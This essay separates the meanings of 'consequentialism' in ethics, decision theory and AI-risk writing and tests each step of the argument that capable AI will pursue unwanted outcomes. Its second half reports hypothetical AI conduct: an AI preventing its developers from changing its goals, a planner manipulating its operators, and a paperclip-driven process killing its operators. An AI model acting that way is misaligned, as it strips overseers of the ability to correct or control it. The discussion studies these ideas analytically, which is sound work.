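# The meanings of "consequentialism" in arguments about AI risk

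## What "consequentialism" means in ethics, decision theory and AI

In ethics, "consequentialism" refers to a family of moral theories in which the rightness of an act depends on how good its results are. Economists and decision theorists describe people as consequentialist when they compare options by what each would lead to. In writing about artificial intelligence, a "consequentialist" is a system that chooses its actions by predicting their effects. A chess program is a consequentialist in this sense, even though it has no moral views. This usage is largely due to the influence of Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to argue that advanced AI could destroy humanity.

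Many arguments that advanced AI is dangerous rely on the AI sense of "consequentialist". They hold that capable thinking is consequentialist, and conclude that capable machines will pursue outcomes people do not want and will be hard to stop. Between premise and conclusion, the word's meaning may shift from how a system thinks to what goals it has or how it behaves when someone gets in its way. Readers need to know which meaning each sentence uses to judge such an argument, so the meanings need separate names.

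### A theory of what makes acts right

Ethical consequentialism is the moral theory that the rightness of an act depends on how good its consequences are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, nothing else counts directly, including the circumstances, the intrinsic nature of the act and anything that happened before it. For example, if Ann promised last year to help Ben move house, an ethical consequentialist gives no weight to the promise itself, but does consider Ben's disappointment, the lost trust and whatever else would follow if Ann stayed at home.

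The best-known version of consequentialism is classic utilitarianism, held by Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick. On this theory, an act is right if and only if it produces more net good than any alternative, pleasure is the only good, and everyone's pleasure counts equally. Later consequentialists have changed nearly every part of this. Some add knowledge, friendship or fairness to the list of goods. Others judge an act by the results one could have expected. On their view, Alice does nothing wrong if she buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home and a freak accident kills the teenager on the way. On the broadest definition, even the absurd theory that acts are right if they increase the number of goats in Texas is consequentialist. All of these theories are about what makes an act right, not how people think.

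The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe coined the word "consequentialism" in 1958 as a term of abuse, and the people she aimed it at soon adopted it, as *Modern Moral Philosophy Before and After Anscombe* (2020) recounts. Scholars still disagree about whether she meant the same thing by it as philosophers do now.

An old objection to utilitarianism is that nobody can work out all the consequences of an act, for every person and for all time. The standard reply distinguishes a criterion of rightness, which is the condition an act must meet to be right, from a decision procedure, which is the method an agent uses to choose. Most utilitarians, including the classic ones, offer their principle only as a criterion. Bentham wrote that nobody should expect people to run through his calculus before every moral judgment, and Mill and Sidgwick made similar remarks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy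 compares this to golf, where the ball obeys the laws of physics although the golfer does not calculate forces before the shot. It also uses the example of investing, where total return is the criterion of a good investment, but the best way to get it may be to buy an index fund and stop picking stocks.

The criterion can even imply that people should not use it to decide what to do. People miscalculate, so a person who always tries to maximize the good may produce less of it than one who keeps promises and tells the truth without calculating. The philosopher Brad Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, argues that consequentialists should prescribe a decision procedure dominated by rules. He adds that this can fit poorly with act-consequentialism, which gives rules no place in the criterion. Other critics object that a principle no one consults has lost its force. Its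 defenders answer that it still helps people choose and revise decision procedures. On either view, a person can accept the moral theory and seldom reason from consequences.

### Choosing actions by their predicted results

Someone can also reason about consequences without needing any view about right and wrong, as a burglar does when he studies an alarm system, predicts when the owners will be out and picks a window accordingly. *Consequentialist cognition*, an article Yudkowsky wrote for the online reference site Arbital, defines consequentialist reasoning as predicting where each course of action leads and choosing one because it is expected to lead to a preferred outcome. The term describes how a system thinks, whatever the system prefers.

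Philosophers have long had a near-equivalent in instrumental rationality, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes as adopting suitable means to one's ends. One of its examples is a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war, and who knows that pressing a certain button will do so. The madman is perfectly coherent in intending to press the button, but theories of value disagree about whether he has any reason to press it.

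Yudkowsky's own example is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that prefers outcomes with more paperclips in them. People often infer that such a machine would try to make itself more intelligent. Arbital sets out four assumptions behind that inference:

1. The machine can forecast the consequences of trying to improve itself and of not trying.
2. Its forecasts are, respectively, more paperclips eventually and fewer paperclips eventually.
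3. It ranks outcomes by how many paperclips they contain.
4. It outputs the immediate action that it predicts will lead to more paperclips in the future.

A system could meet some of these conditions and fail others. A machine with excellent forecasts but no ranking of outcomes could predict exactly what self-improvement would do, yet have no reason to attempt it. A machine with both forecasts and a ranking might still act on some other basis, just as a person who values health above all may smoke out of habit. Intelligence in the everyday sense mainly concerns the forecasts, so the ranking and its link to action also need an explanation.

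Reasoning of this kind is common. People usually go to an airport to get somewhere else, such as Oxford. A chess program that searches far ahead in the game tree picks its moves by their expected results, including the opponent's replies, so it is a consequentialist reasoner, but only about chess. Yudkowsky finds humans distinctive because their forecasts cross from one domain to another. For example, a good chess move wins a game, which wins a tournament, which brings prize money, which pays for a rented car, which the winner drives to the supermarket for milk. A machine that could follow such chains would be a consequentialist about the real world, and the arguments about AI risk concern machines of this kind.

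One way to do such reasoning is backward chaining, which means starting from the desired outcome, asking what would bring it about, then what would bring that about, and so on until reaching an action that is available now. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Protein Reinforcement and DNA Consequentialism*, describes a 1970 experiment that isolates this skill. The experimenter locks food in a transparent box, locks the key to that box in a second transparent box, and so on through five boxes. A similar series leads to nothing. The animal then chooses between two keys, one for the first box of each series. It has to work back from the food to know which key to take, and chimpanzees can learn to do this.

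### Acting as if aiming at a result

Pseudoconsequentialism is Yudkowsky's word for acting as if aiming at a result without forecasting it, because past selection or training favoured what produced that result. The leading example is natural selection. It is roughly true that spiders weave webs in order to catch prey, but evolution has no mind, and no model of the world with which to predict that a web will catch a fly. Genes that led to good webs left more copies of themselves, and over millions of years that has much the same effect as choosing a design for its future results.

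The chain of causes can be very long. A male squirrel that eats a nut in autumn stores fat, survives the winter, mates in spring and later has offspring. No squirrel thinks this through, but selection has shaped squirrels to behave as though something had. In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky wrote that natural selection "sort-of reasons consequentially, but only by depending on the actual consequences." A forecaster can take account of an event before it happens, but selection acts only after the event has happened and animals have died.

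Training can have the same effect on a machine. Suppose a program learns the video game Pong by reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour preceded a reward. The program may only repeat the kinds of moves that led to wins before, without predicting what will happen if it moves the paddle. Those moves still lead to wins as long as the game stays the same.

Because of that proviso, a change in the environment can serve as a test to distinguish a pseudoconsequentialist from a real forecaster, though the two can behave identically in a stable environment. Natural selection did not respond immediately when humans began to use birth control, and human bodies still carry the results of selection in a world without it. An agent that foresaw the reproductive consequences of its actions and cared about nothing else would have stopped using contraceptives as soon as it understood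 them. The test is imperfect because a forecaster with a poor model will also miss a change.

Some arguments do not depend on whether a system forecasts the consequences of its actions. Instrumental convergence is the claim that many different final goals give reason to seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. According to Arbital, reasoning about such means generally relies on *at least* pseudoconsequentialism, so a system rewarded in training for acquiring resources might acquire them without thinking about why. If the system cannot forecast, however, there is less reason to expect the same behaviour in circumstances unlike its training. A process without foresight can also produce systems that have it, as natural selection eventually produced humans.

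### Behaviour, consistent choice and desire

Both definitions so far concern where behaviour comes from, whereas an observer could in principle recognize goal-directed behaviour without knowing how the system works inside. It is behaviour that keeps reaching the same kind of outcome when circumstances change and obstacles appear. A dog shows it when it finds the gate shut, tries the gap in the hedge and then digs under the fence. Chess against a much stronger opponent illustrates the strong form, because the weaker player cannot predict the opponent's moves but is confident that the opponent will win. Goal-directedness comes in degrees, depending on how many kinds of obstacle the system can get around, and a system may have a great deal of it in one setting and none in another.

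A system is a coherent utility maximizer if its choices, taken together, can be described as maximizing the expected value of a single utility function. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, higher for better, and its expected value is the average of those numbers weighted by how likely each outcome is. Someone who would pay a penny to swap a banana for an apple, another to swap the apple for a cherry and a third to swap the cherry for a banana is not a coherent utility maximizer. After all three swaps, they have the original banana and three pence less. Coherence theorems, the best known of which is by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, show that preferences obeying certain axioms can be represented by a utility function. This representation describes the system's preferences and can be accurate even if the system never computes a utility.

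An outcome preference is a desire for the world to be a certain way in the future, as opposed to a desire to act in a certain way now. Two people may both care about honesty. One wants there to be fewer lies in the world, and might tell a lie today to prevent five tomorrow. The other wants not to lie, and would not tell that lie even to prevent the five. Only the first has an outcome preference about lying. An outcome preference requires more than the "preference over ends" in Yudkowsky's definition, because a system can rank ends for a single task, on someone else's instructions, and have no lasting desire for any of them.

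A consequentialist plan is one that someone or something selected because carrying it out would bring about a given result. An office evacuation plan is an example, even though the sheet of paper has no desires and makes no forecasts, and the people who follow it in a fire need not know why it sends them down the back stairs.

Decision theorists use the word in a further sense in the theory of dynamic choice, which deals with agents who make several decisions in sequence. There, a consequentialist rule depends only on the options and payoffs that still lie ahead, not on how the agent came to face them. The economist Peter Hammond did much to establish this use. *Consequentialism and sequential choice* (Levi 2012) quotes the opening of Hammond's 1988 paper, which calls it an "almost unquestioned hypothesis" of the field that acts are valued by their consequences. *Prerationality as Avoiding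 Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond 2022) shows that if an agent's behaviour in every finite decision tree is to avoid consequences it could have predicted it would regret, its preferences must satisfy several of the main axioms of expected utility theory.

A comment on *‘Consequentialism’ is being used to mean several different things*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates the usage with an addictive drug. The agent would most like to take the drug once and stop, would next prefer never to take it, and would least like to take it indefinitely. But one dose will make the agent addicted, and it will then prefer to keep taking the drug. It will do so if it follows a rule that considers only future outcomes, judged by present preferences. Under a rule called "resolute choice", it will stop because that was the plan. Resolute choice is *non*-consequentialist in this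 usage because it bases the decision on a past plan, even though it produces the outcome that the agent originally ranked highest. A writer on AI would probably call an agent that carried out its plan a very good consequentialist.

### Five cases

The table applies six of these meanings to five cases. It omits the dynamic-choice meaning, which classifies rules for sequences of decisions, because most of the cases do not specify such a rule.

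| | Ethical consequentialism | Consequentialist reasoning | Pseudoconsequentialism | Goal-directed behaviour | Coherent utility maximization | Outcome preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route planner | No | Yes | No | Depends | Yes | Depends |
| Trained Pong player | No | No | Yes | Yes | Depends | No |
| Robot that twitches at random | No | No | No | No | Depends | No |
| Utilitarian who lives by rules | Yes | Depends | Depends | Depends | Depends | Yes |
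| Paperclip maximizer | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A car's route planner has no moral views, but it predicts how long each route will take and picks the quickest, so it reasons from consequences. Because its forecasts are explicit, it is not a pseudoconsequentialist. Its choices among routes fit a single utility function in which shorter expected journeys score higher. It shows goal-directed behaviour if it recalculates after every missed turn and keeps guiding the car to the same address, but not if it only prints a single set of directions. Whether it has outcome preferences is the hardest question. It ranks arrivals by time, and if a ranking is enough, then it has a preference about the future. But the driver supplied the destination, and the planner does nothing if the driver gives up and goes home, so on a more demanding notion of wanting it has no such preference.

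The Pong player described earlier repeats what won before. It forecasts nothing, and past training explains its success, so its entries under reasoning and pseudoconsequentialism are the reverse of the planner's. It meets the ball from positions and at speeds that vary between rallies, which is goal-directed behaviour within the game. Its coherence depends on how well training went. A near-perfect player's moves will look like the maximization of one quantity, while a mediocre player may favour one kind of position over another in some rallies and do the opposite in others. Although the training process favoured winning, nothing inside the player represents a future in which it has won, so it has no outcome preferences. All of this assumes that the network did not learn to look ahead. If it did, it would be a consequentialist reasoner, and we might not be able to tell from its score alone.

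For the twitching robot, almost every answer is no. It makes no forecasts, was not selected for any result and does not keep reaching any particular outcome. The exception is coherent utility maximization, because a utility function that gives every outcome the same value fits the robot perfectly. A system that is indifferent between all outcomes loses nothing by twitching. If the function has to rate some outcomes above others, random twitching does not fit.

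The utilitarian who lives by rules accepts the moral theory and presumably wants the world to go well. Whether she is a consequentialist in the other senses depends on where her rules came from and whether she would change them. If she chose them by predicting their effects, she reasoned from consequences once and now mostly does not. If she took them from her upbringing or instincts, she may be closer to a pseudoconsequentialist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the view that people should usually follow their moral intuitions because those intuitions evolved to maximize utility in likely circumstances, which would have happened through natural selection without anyone predicting their effects. Her behaviour is goal-directed with respect to the general good if she changes her rules when they stop serving it, and much less so if she keeps them whatever happens. Her choices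 may also be coherent, but a rule against lying and a rule about loyalty to friends may instead lead her to rank the same two outcomes differently on different days.

Most of the answers for the paperclip maximizer follow from how Yudkowsky set it up. It forecasts, ranks futures by one number, and acts on the ranking, and if it is capable enough it will get around obstacles. It holds no theory of what makes acts right, and it could understand every moral theory and still prefer paperclips.

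The paperclip maximizer is also the field's stock example, and the only case in the table where forecasts, persistent behaviour, coherent choices and a wish about the future certainly occur together. Someone who learned the word from this example would have little reason to notice that a system can have some of these properties without the others. The planner and the Pong player differ on almost all of them, yet people have called both consequentialist.

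### How the meanings got mixed up

The cognitive sense of "consequentialism" had precedents outside AI safety, though people in the field treat it as Yudkowsky's coinage. On their account, he took the name of the moral theory that agents *should* base their actions on consequences and used it to describe agents that *do*. His *Protein Reinforcement and DNA Consequentialism*, from November 2007, already defines consequentialist reasoning as "backward chaining from goal to action". Hammond had used the word in decision theory nearly two decades earlier. In psychology, *Risk as feelings* (2001), by George Loewenstein and colleagues, described almost all existing theories of choice under risk as "cognitive and consequentialist", meaning that they portray people as weighing how desirable and how likely the possible outcomes are. That sense is close to Yudkowsky's and has nothing to do with morality.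 Yudkowsky applied the word to machines, and by extension to natural selection, for an audience that mostly knew it from ethics.

The Effective Altruism Forum post on the meanings of "consequentialism" argues that people in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good using evidence and calculation, mix up three things. The first is the ethical theory. The second is what Yudkowsky means, an agent that weighs possible actions and picks the one with the best expected utility, which the post calls "Decision Consequentialism". The third is "Explicit Consequence Analysis", the habit of making choices using explicit estimates of probability and value. The post argues that people who mix these up come to believe that they must optimize everything all the time and that failing to do so is a moral fault. It suggests, without data, that this may be linked to burnout in the movement,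 though one commenter doubts that burnout is more common there than among other ambitious professionals.

The post also points out that ethical consequentialism doesn't follow from the mathematical results showing that agents with inconsistent preferences will accept some series of trades that leaves them worse off. Those results don't establish what an agent ought to value. Although the post was written to separate the meanings of "consequentialism", its "Decision Consequentialism" covers both the process of weighing up actions by their results and the property of maximizing one utility function. The Pong player might in principle have that property without using that process.

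The clearest example is a post by Raemon on LessWrong, the forum where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place. Raemon first titled it "What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Consequentialism?" It is now titled *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (2022), though its web address still contains the old word. The post reconstructs a conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth about why Yudkowsky repeatedly failed to convey his claim that consequentialism pervades optimization, even to well-informed colleagues who already thought that aligning AI was hard.

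Some of the comments suggest one reason. One reader, who knew the word from moral philosophy, got lost at the post's claim that consequentialism is useful for almost any goal, and asked why judging the morality of actions by their consequences should be a useful subgoal for a machine. Another could not tell whether the post distinguished consequentialism from "thinking and predicting", and guessed that many AI researchers outside the LessWrong community would agree with the idea but object to the label. Someone replied that the usage was natural and proposed treating the moral theory as a subset of the wider notion. That would be wrong if it meant that all ethical consequentialists reason from consequences, since a utilitarian may live by rules. When someone asked whether the concept had a better name, the suggestion "goal-directed" met with approval.

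The new title removes the ethical misreading, but it replaces a word for a way of reasoning with a word for a pattern of behaviour, and the post still uses "consequentialism" throughout. Readers expecting an account of how AI systems behave will find that the post's central example is an oracle, which answers questions and prints plans for other people to carry out.

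## The argument that capable AI will pursue outcomes, and the meaning each step needs

An oracle that only prints plans is relevant to the argument about machines that pursue outcomes because proponents of the argument think much of the danger lies in the plans themselves, whoever draws them up or carries them out. Yudkowsky tried to explain why to Richard Ngo, a less pessimistic AI researcher, in text messages they exchanged on two days in September 2021. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, moderated.

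Ngo suggested that systems trained mainly to understand the world might become far more intelligent than people while remaining less "agentic", by which he roughly meant less disposed to pursue large aims over long periods. Such systems could help solve the alignment problem (getting AI to do what its makers intend) before anyone built more dangerous ones. Yudkowsky doubted this, and much of the conversation is about why.

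His claims are about AI that can do very difficult work, so a harmless chess program is not a counterexample to them. He expected that once a few groups could build AI capable of destroying the world, many more would be able to within three months to two years. He thought someone would therefore have to use an early system for a "pivotal act", a feat big enough to stop that from happening. His usual example was building self-replicating nanomachines that melt the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI, though he said he had something easier in mind.

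### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky pointed out that humans have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex". They design cars and prove theorems with abilities that evolved for chipping stone handaxes and dealing with other humans. He called what these activities share "deep problem-solving patterns". The core of these patterns is a search that works out the results of possible actions, scores those results, and looks for an action whose result scores highly. He contrasted them with the mass of memorized "shallow patterns" that he thought made up GPT-3, a leading language model of the time.

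Mathematicians search in this way when they prove a minor theorem because it will help with a bigger one. Science requires more of this search, because a scientist testing two hypotheses must find an experiment whose result depends on which is true. That means looking for a physical arrangement with particular effects. Engineers and burglars studying an alarm do the same.

If these tasks share a skill, a machine that learns one will be close to learning the others. Yudkowsky compared this to training a system to drive red cars. Developers may be able to make the system refuse to drive blue cars, but they would find it very hard to make one that drives red cars expertly and can't drive blue ones, because hardly anything it learns about driving depends on the paint. Similarly, he expected a system that could design nanomachines to be close to one that could manipulate its operators, even if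 nobody had trained it to manipulate people.

Yudkowsky meant this as a claim about what happens by default, and he corrected several summaries that made it sound as if it must always hold. He said that people with enough understanding could build a superintelligence that believes 2 + 2 = 5. He also allowed that a machine might become superhuman at proving theorems without being agentic, if a simple outer program directed its search, but he didn't see how anyone could save the world with theorems alone.

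The comparison with cars makes Yudkowsky's claim easy to grasp but does little to support it. Everyone knows that paint makes no difference to driving, but Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether nanotechnology and manipulation differ as little as red and blue cars. Ngo noted that people who don't know the mechanisms behind human abilities will tend to lump those abilities together. Yudkowsky agreed that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears would be too quick to assume that any creature that sees can also hear.

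Ngo also asked why aiming at results should be more natural for a machine than following rules. Yudkowsky answered that the world is complicated, so even a simple goal requires complicated behaviour. Replacing the goal with rules would require working out in advance what to do about every observation, and the rulebook would become unmanageably long. He thought bureaucracies write such rulebooks anyway because people don't trust officials to reason honestly from a goal.

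### Cats, time machines and plans

When Ngo asked where the consequentialism was in an animal, Yudkowsky replied that a whole cat is a "baby consequentialist". Wherever the mouse starts, the cat finds movements that catch it. But much of the cat's brain may do no forecasting. When the cat misses a mouse, small adjustments happen all over its brain that change how it responds next time. These responses all tend toward catching mice because past successes and failures shaped them. Someone who inspected the neurons one by one would not find consequentialism in them. In the terms of the previous section, the cat's behaviour is goal-directed and its brain is largely pseudoconsequentialist. Yudkowsky used "consequentialist" for both.

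Yudkowsky went further with an imaginary time machine that malfunctions and emits whatever outputs will in fact lead to more paperclips. It has no mind and predicts nothing, but if killing its operators would lead to more paperclips, it will emit something that kills them. Yudkowsky argued that it is a fact about the world that this would produce more paperclips, so a process powerful enough to find such outputs is dangerous however it works inside. He had first seen this while writing a story about a self-consistent time loop. The loop killed the people who built the machine, because if they had lived they would have closed it.

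The time machine shows that a thing can be dangerous without thinking. But Yudkowsky stipulates that it favours futures with more paperclips and that its outputs bring them about. The example therefore can't show that a machine able to solve hard problems would favour any particular future.

Ngo then asked whether a planning system could be non-consequentialist about the plans it outputs, in the way that the visual cortex is non-consequentialist about the objects it recognizes. Yudkowsky said that this was like asking for "nonwet water". He said that the consequentialist part is "the work you're trying to do", not the system that does it. If a plan works, following it leads from the present situation to a particular result, whether a person, a program or a time machine produced it. Ngo proposed a planner that considers only hypothetical situations, and Yudkowsky replied that one line of code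 could point it at the real one.

Soares later summed up this part of the argument as "The consequentialism is in the plan, not the cognition". He imagined a start-up plan that makes the founder rich and famous almost every time someone follows it. To be that reliable, the plan has to deal with whatever goes wrong, so it might explain how to spot a competitor, analyse the psychology of its managers and put pressure on their weak points. The plan would be alarming even if whatever wrote it had no objectives.

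### All the plans that would cure cancer

John Wentworth argues for a similar conclusion by considering how many plans there are of each kind. In *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, Raemon's reconstruction of their conversation, Wentworth imagines a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. Most plans fail. Most of those that might work involve acquiring resources, and also involve consequentialism, since working out what leads to a goal is a fairly simple and effective way to reach it.

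Wentworth then compares how much information it takes to specify different kinds of plan. "Do whatever gets results" is short. Human values are complicated, so a plan that cures cancer and also respects them takes much longer to specify. He concludes that most plans that work acquire resources in ways unfriendly to human values. So far he has only listed plans, without supposing that any agent chooses or carries them out.

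An optimist might propose asking an honest, transparent oracle for a hundred plans, expecting about half to be reasonable, then reading them all and throwing out the rest. Raemon raises two problems with this, and Wentworth agrees. The readers may be unable to tell which plans are harmful, and good plans may be so rare that finding one would require reading an enormous number. Training the oracle to give only reasonable-looking plans might help, but it might also favour harmful plans that look harmless. Wentworth thinks the problem lies in how hard the search is, and that people mistakenly locate it in the AI that decides and acts.

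The argument makes the doubtful assumption that an oracle's plans will resemble a random sample of the plans that work. Most brick structures that would keep out the rain would make terrible houses, but builders don't choose among them at random. Likewise, a system trained on human writing about medicine will probably start with hospitals and clinical trials. Wentworth's argument also needs familiar kinds of plan to fail on sufficiently hard tasks, so that the search has to go far beyond them. Ngo, commenting on the post, essentially asked how hard a task has to be before this happens.

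### Why not leave it out?

If reasoning about consequences is dangerous, people could try to build AI without it. Yudkowsky's article on Arbital discusses two proposals for doing this. One is an oracle that only answers questions. The other is a machine that imitates a particular person as closely as possible and so never selects actions by their results. But many people who propose oracles want to ask them for plans that humans would carry out. And a machine that imitates someone working out how to reach a goal must represent that reasoning internally.

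Yudkowsky also worries that reasoning about consequences may appear whenever designers optimize anything hard enough. If they search a wide enough range of possible policies, some of the most effective will involve working out what to do along the way. A sufficiently capable system may even need such reasoning internally, for example to decide what to think about next. He doesn't conclude that removing it is impossible, but he expects that removing it will often make the AI much less useful.

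These are reasons to expect useful AI to contain consequentialist reasoning, but they don't show what goals that reasoning will serve. A machine that imitates a kind doctor would have to represent her reasoning, and would presumably represent her kindness too.

### Wanting without feelings

Since 2021 Yudkowsky and Soares have increasingly used the ordinary word "want". They define it in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (*Resources for Chapter 3*) so that an AI wants something if its behaviour is goal-directed, whether or not it has anything like human feelings.

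*The Road to Wanting*, another page of the supplement, explains why they expect such behaviour from capable systems. A rock that rolls downhill doesn't want anything in this sense, but a rock that kept changing course to avoid getting stuck in ravines would. A thermostat has a trace of this kind of wanting because it keeps a house between 70 and 74 degrees Fahrenheit in all sorts of weather, though it will run the heater endlessly if its thermometer sticks at 67.

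Insects can do better. In 1915 the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre described a digger wasp that drags a cricket to the entrance of her burrow and inspects the inside before taking the cricket in. When Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away during the inspection, the wasp dragged it back to the entrance and inspected again, all forty times he tried it. But in another colony of the same species, a wasp learned after two or three rounds to take the cricket straight in. Yudkowsky and Soares speculate that a beaver can go further by noticing that one kind of twig keeps breaking and looking for another kind.

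They think evolution kept producing animals like these because flexible strategies overcome more obstacles than fixed routines do. They compare a driver who has memorized a series of turns with one who has learned the street map and can plot a route between any two points. In their view, training that rewards performance will favour the equivalent of the map, along with ways to search for routes and judge where they lead. This can happen gradually, since even a little planning is useful.

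This is a good argument for expecting capable machines to plan, but a weaker one for expecting them to have goals of their own. A machine can plan well toward goals that someone else sets, just as a taxi driver who knows the whole map can go wherever the passenger asks.

### The six steps

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that Yudkowsky and Soares "do not cleanly lay out their premises" and rarely define their concepts precisely. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah had tried to lay out the argument in November 2021, when he sent Yudkowsky a numbered summary of what Yudkowsky had told Ngo. Shah and Yudkowsky later published the summary with Yudkowsky's corrections. In Shah's version, high-impact plans require consequentialist reasoning, so people who keep selecting for impressive systems will eventually get systems that reason this way. The selection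 does not determine what goals the plans serve, and survival and power help achieve most goals. Yudkowsky objected to Shah calling this Yudkowsky's "main argument", because Yudkowsky had fitted it to Ngo's questions. He also wanted the conclusion to be that we should expect a catastrophe "by default".

The six-step argument divides the same case more finely, so that each step depends on a different meaning or combination of meanings.

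| Step | Claim | Meaning it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hard tasks need plans selected for their results. | Consequentialist plan |
| 2 | Systems that do such tasks reason about results, or past selection shaped them to act as if they did. | Consequentialist reasoning or pseudoconsequentialism |
| 3 | Such systems steer toward the same outcomes across situations. | Goal-directed behaviour |
| 4 | As they become more capable, their goals come to fit one utility function. | Coherent utility maximization |
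| 5 | Those goals concern the future of the world, so power and resources help. | Outcome preferences |
| 6 | Unless the goals match ours, the result is catastrophic. | Outcome preferences that conflict with human ones |

Step 1 is true of a task if neither luck nor a fixed routine is enough to complete it. Adding up a thousand numbers is laborious, but a routine is enough. Founding a successful company in a competitive industry takes more than a routine, because what works depends on what customers and rivals do. This is the easiest step to accept, because accepting it requires no view about what produces the plan.

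Step 2 requires the selecting to happen either inside the AI or in the process that shaped it. Showing that a language model only repeats patterns from its training doesn't refute the step, because the step allows for pseudoconsequentialism. But past selection is a poor guide to new circumstances, and nobody has ever done the tasks that matter most to this argument. For those tasks, defenders probably need the system to make real forecasts.

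Step 3 can mean that a system pursues a goal within a single task, as when it overcomes every obstacle to booking a flight and then stops. It can also mean that the system keeps pursuing the same outcomes from one task to the next, including when someone tries to stop it. The later steps need the second meaning. One way to test for it is to give the system many different jobs that each include the same opportunity to do something else. If the system keeps using that opportunity for the same end, whatever its users asked for, then step 3 is true of it in the second sense.

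Step 4 requires a utility function that rates some outcomes above others, since one that rates them all equally would fit the robot that twitches at random. Yudkowsky thinks that training a system on difficult enough tasks makes its parts learn to work together, so that it stops "stepping on [its] own feet". His Arbital article gives a similar example from chess. A weak program might be described as liking to control the centre of the board, but a very strong one gives up the centre whenever that helps it win, so the only description that still fits is that it makes winning moves. One reader asked whether this would still be true if two superhuman programs had recognizably different styles, one attacking and one defensive. There is a separate dispute over whether theorems about consistent choice support step 4.

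Step 5 doesn't depend on step 4. People find money useful even though their desires are confused and changing. A single utility function would make a system's pursuit of power more consistent, but defenders of the argument who lost the dispute about step 4 could still go directly from step 3 to step 5.

Step 5 requires the system to care how the world will be after it has acted. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a post that reprints parts of the book's supplement, gives the example of an AI that wants to fill the world with titanium cubes. The AI is more likely to succeed if it survives and has plenty of resources. It also has a reason to stop its developers from changing its goal, because there would probably be fewer cubes if it no longer wanted them. None of this applies to a system that only wants to answer the current question truthfully and doesn't care what happens afterwards.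 The claim that training would produce preferences like the cube-maker's needs a separate argument.

Step 6 adds claims about what the goals are, how powerful the system is and whether anyone can correct it. Shah accepted that high-impact plans require consequentialist reasoning, but replied that such reasoning is frightening only to the extent that it is aimed at a bad goal. He thought there was a real chance that the goal would be good enough without much work on alignment. Barnett and colleagues, who are more dismissive, argue that training shapes an AI network's behaviour much more directly than evolution could shape a brain through the genome, so developers largely get what they train for. They also expect AI to pass through many intermediate levels of power, at which people can find and fix problems.

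The table doesn't include ethical consequentialism. No step requires the AI to hold a view about what makes acts right, and readers can think human extinction would be a catastrophe without being utilitarians.

### How one word can replace the missing premises

Here is a short version of the argument that uses "consequentialist" throughout:

1. Curing cancer takes consequentialist planning.
2. So an AI that can cure cancer is a consequentialist.
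3. Consequentialists care about consequences.
4. Anything that cares about consequences has a use for power and resources.
5. So an AI that can cure cancer has a use for power and resources.

This argument gets from step 1 of the full argument to step 5 in a few lines, but it must contain a mistake, because the same reasoning leads to an absurd conclusion about the route planner in a car. Finding the quickest way across a city takes consequentialist planning. A route planner can do this, so it is a consequentialist, so it cares about consequences and has a use for power and resources.

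In line 1, "consequentialist" describes a plan. In line 2, it describes a system that reasons about results, such as the route planner. Line 3 is true of such systems only if "care about" means "take into account", but line 4 and the alarming conclusion depend on it meaning "want to turn out a certain way".

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made much the same complaint about "want" in a comment on Soares (2023). That post, *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, argued that AI cannot become good at long tasks without behaving more as if it wants things. If an AI counts as wanting X whenever it finds good ways to get X for someone who asks, then people can change what it wants by asking for something else. Arguments about AI risk depend on the AI wanting things that its users can't control in this way. It seemed to him "a sleight of hand" to say that a system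 that completes a long task wanted to complete it by definition, and then that an AI that wants something will undermine safety measures.

The conclusion does follow if defenders add what the short version leaves out:

- From step 1 to step 2: the AI selects the plan itself, and developers have no way to get the task done without building something that selects plans by forecasting or by the effects of past selection.
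- From step 2 to step 3: the AI uses this ability for the same ends in one situation after another, whatever its users ask for, and continues when the obstacle is a person.
- From step 3 to step 4: as the AI becomes more capable, conflicts among its goals disappear, until a utility function that rates some outcomes above others describes its choices.
- From step 4 to step 5: this utility function ranks states of the world that go well beyond the current task, and power improves the outcome by more than it costs to acquire.
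- From step 5 to step 6: the ranking leaves out things that people need or value, the AI is powerful enough to act on it anyway, and nobody corrects the AI in time.

The first step on this list, from plan to planner, needs an argument, because a plan can work without its user having planned anything. A technician who follows the instructions for making a vaccine carries out a consequentialist plan, but other people did the searching years before. Commenters on Soares's post quote his argument that this can't be the usual case for hard tasks, because the world is too large and unpredictable for anyone to write out a complete plan in advance. A biologist who tried would have to say what to do after every possible result of every experiment, and the list would quickly become enormous. It is much easier to have something that looks at the actual results and then decides what to do next.

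This shows that some planner has to be present during the work, but the AI may be only part of that planner. One commenter suggests asking the AI at each point which action would be best. Soares had anticipated something like this in 2021, when he said that an AI and a human who keep replanning together still amount to a consequentialist plan if what they do works. He may be right, but in that case the pair pursues the outcome over months, and the AI might only answer one question at a time. The commenter compares such a system to a corporation, which can achieve long-term goals that many of its employees don't share. The bridging premise therefore needs a reason to expect that the AI will do the selecting on its own. Speed may be such a reason, since the work slows down whenever people have to ask a question or check an answer.

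A change of meaning can also make the argument look weaker than it is. Yudkowsky and Soares define wanting by behaviour, so steps 1 to 6 don't depend on machines having feelings, though people sometimes reply that machines can't want anything without them. Critics who take "consequentialist" in the ethical sense may object that no company would build a utilitarian robot, but the argument doesn't assume that one would. A cat pursues outcomes even though inspecting its brain would reveal no explicit list of goals, so the absence of such a list in a network doesn't show that the network pursues none.

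### The reply that the meanings are one structure

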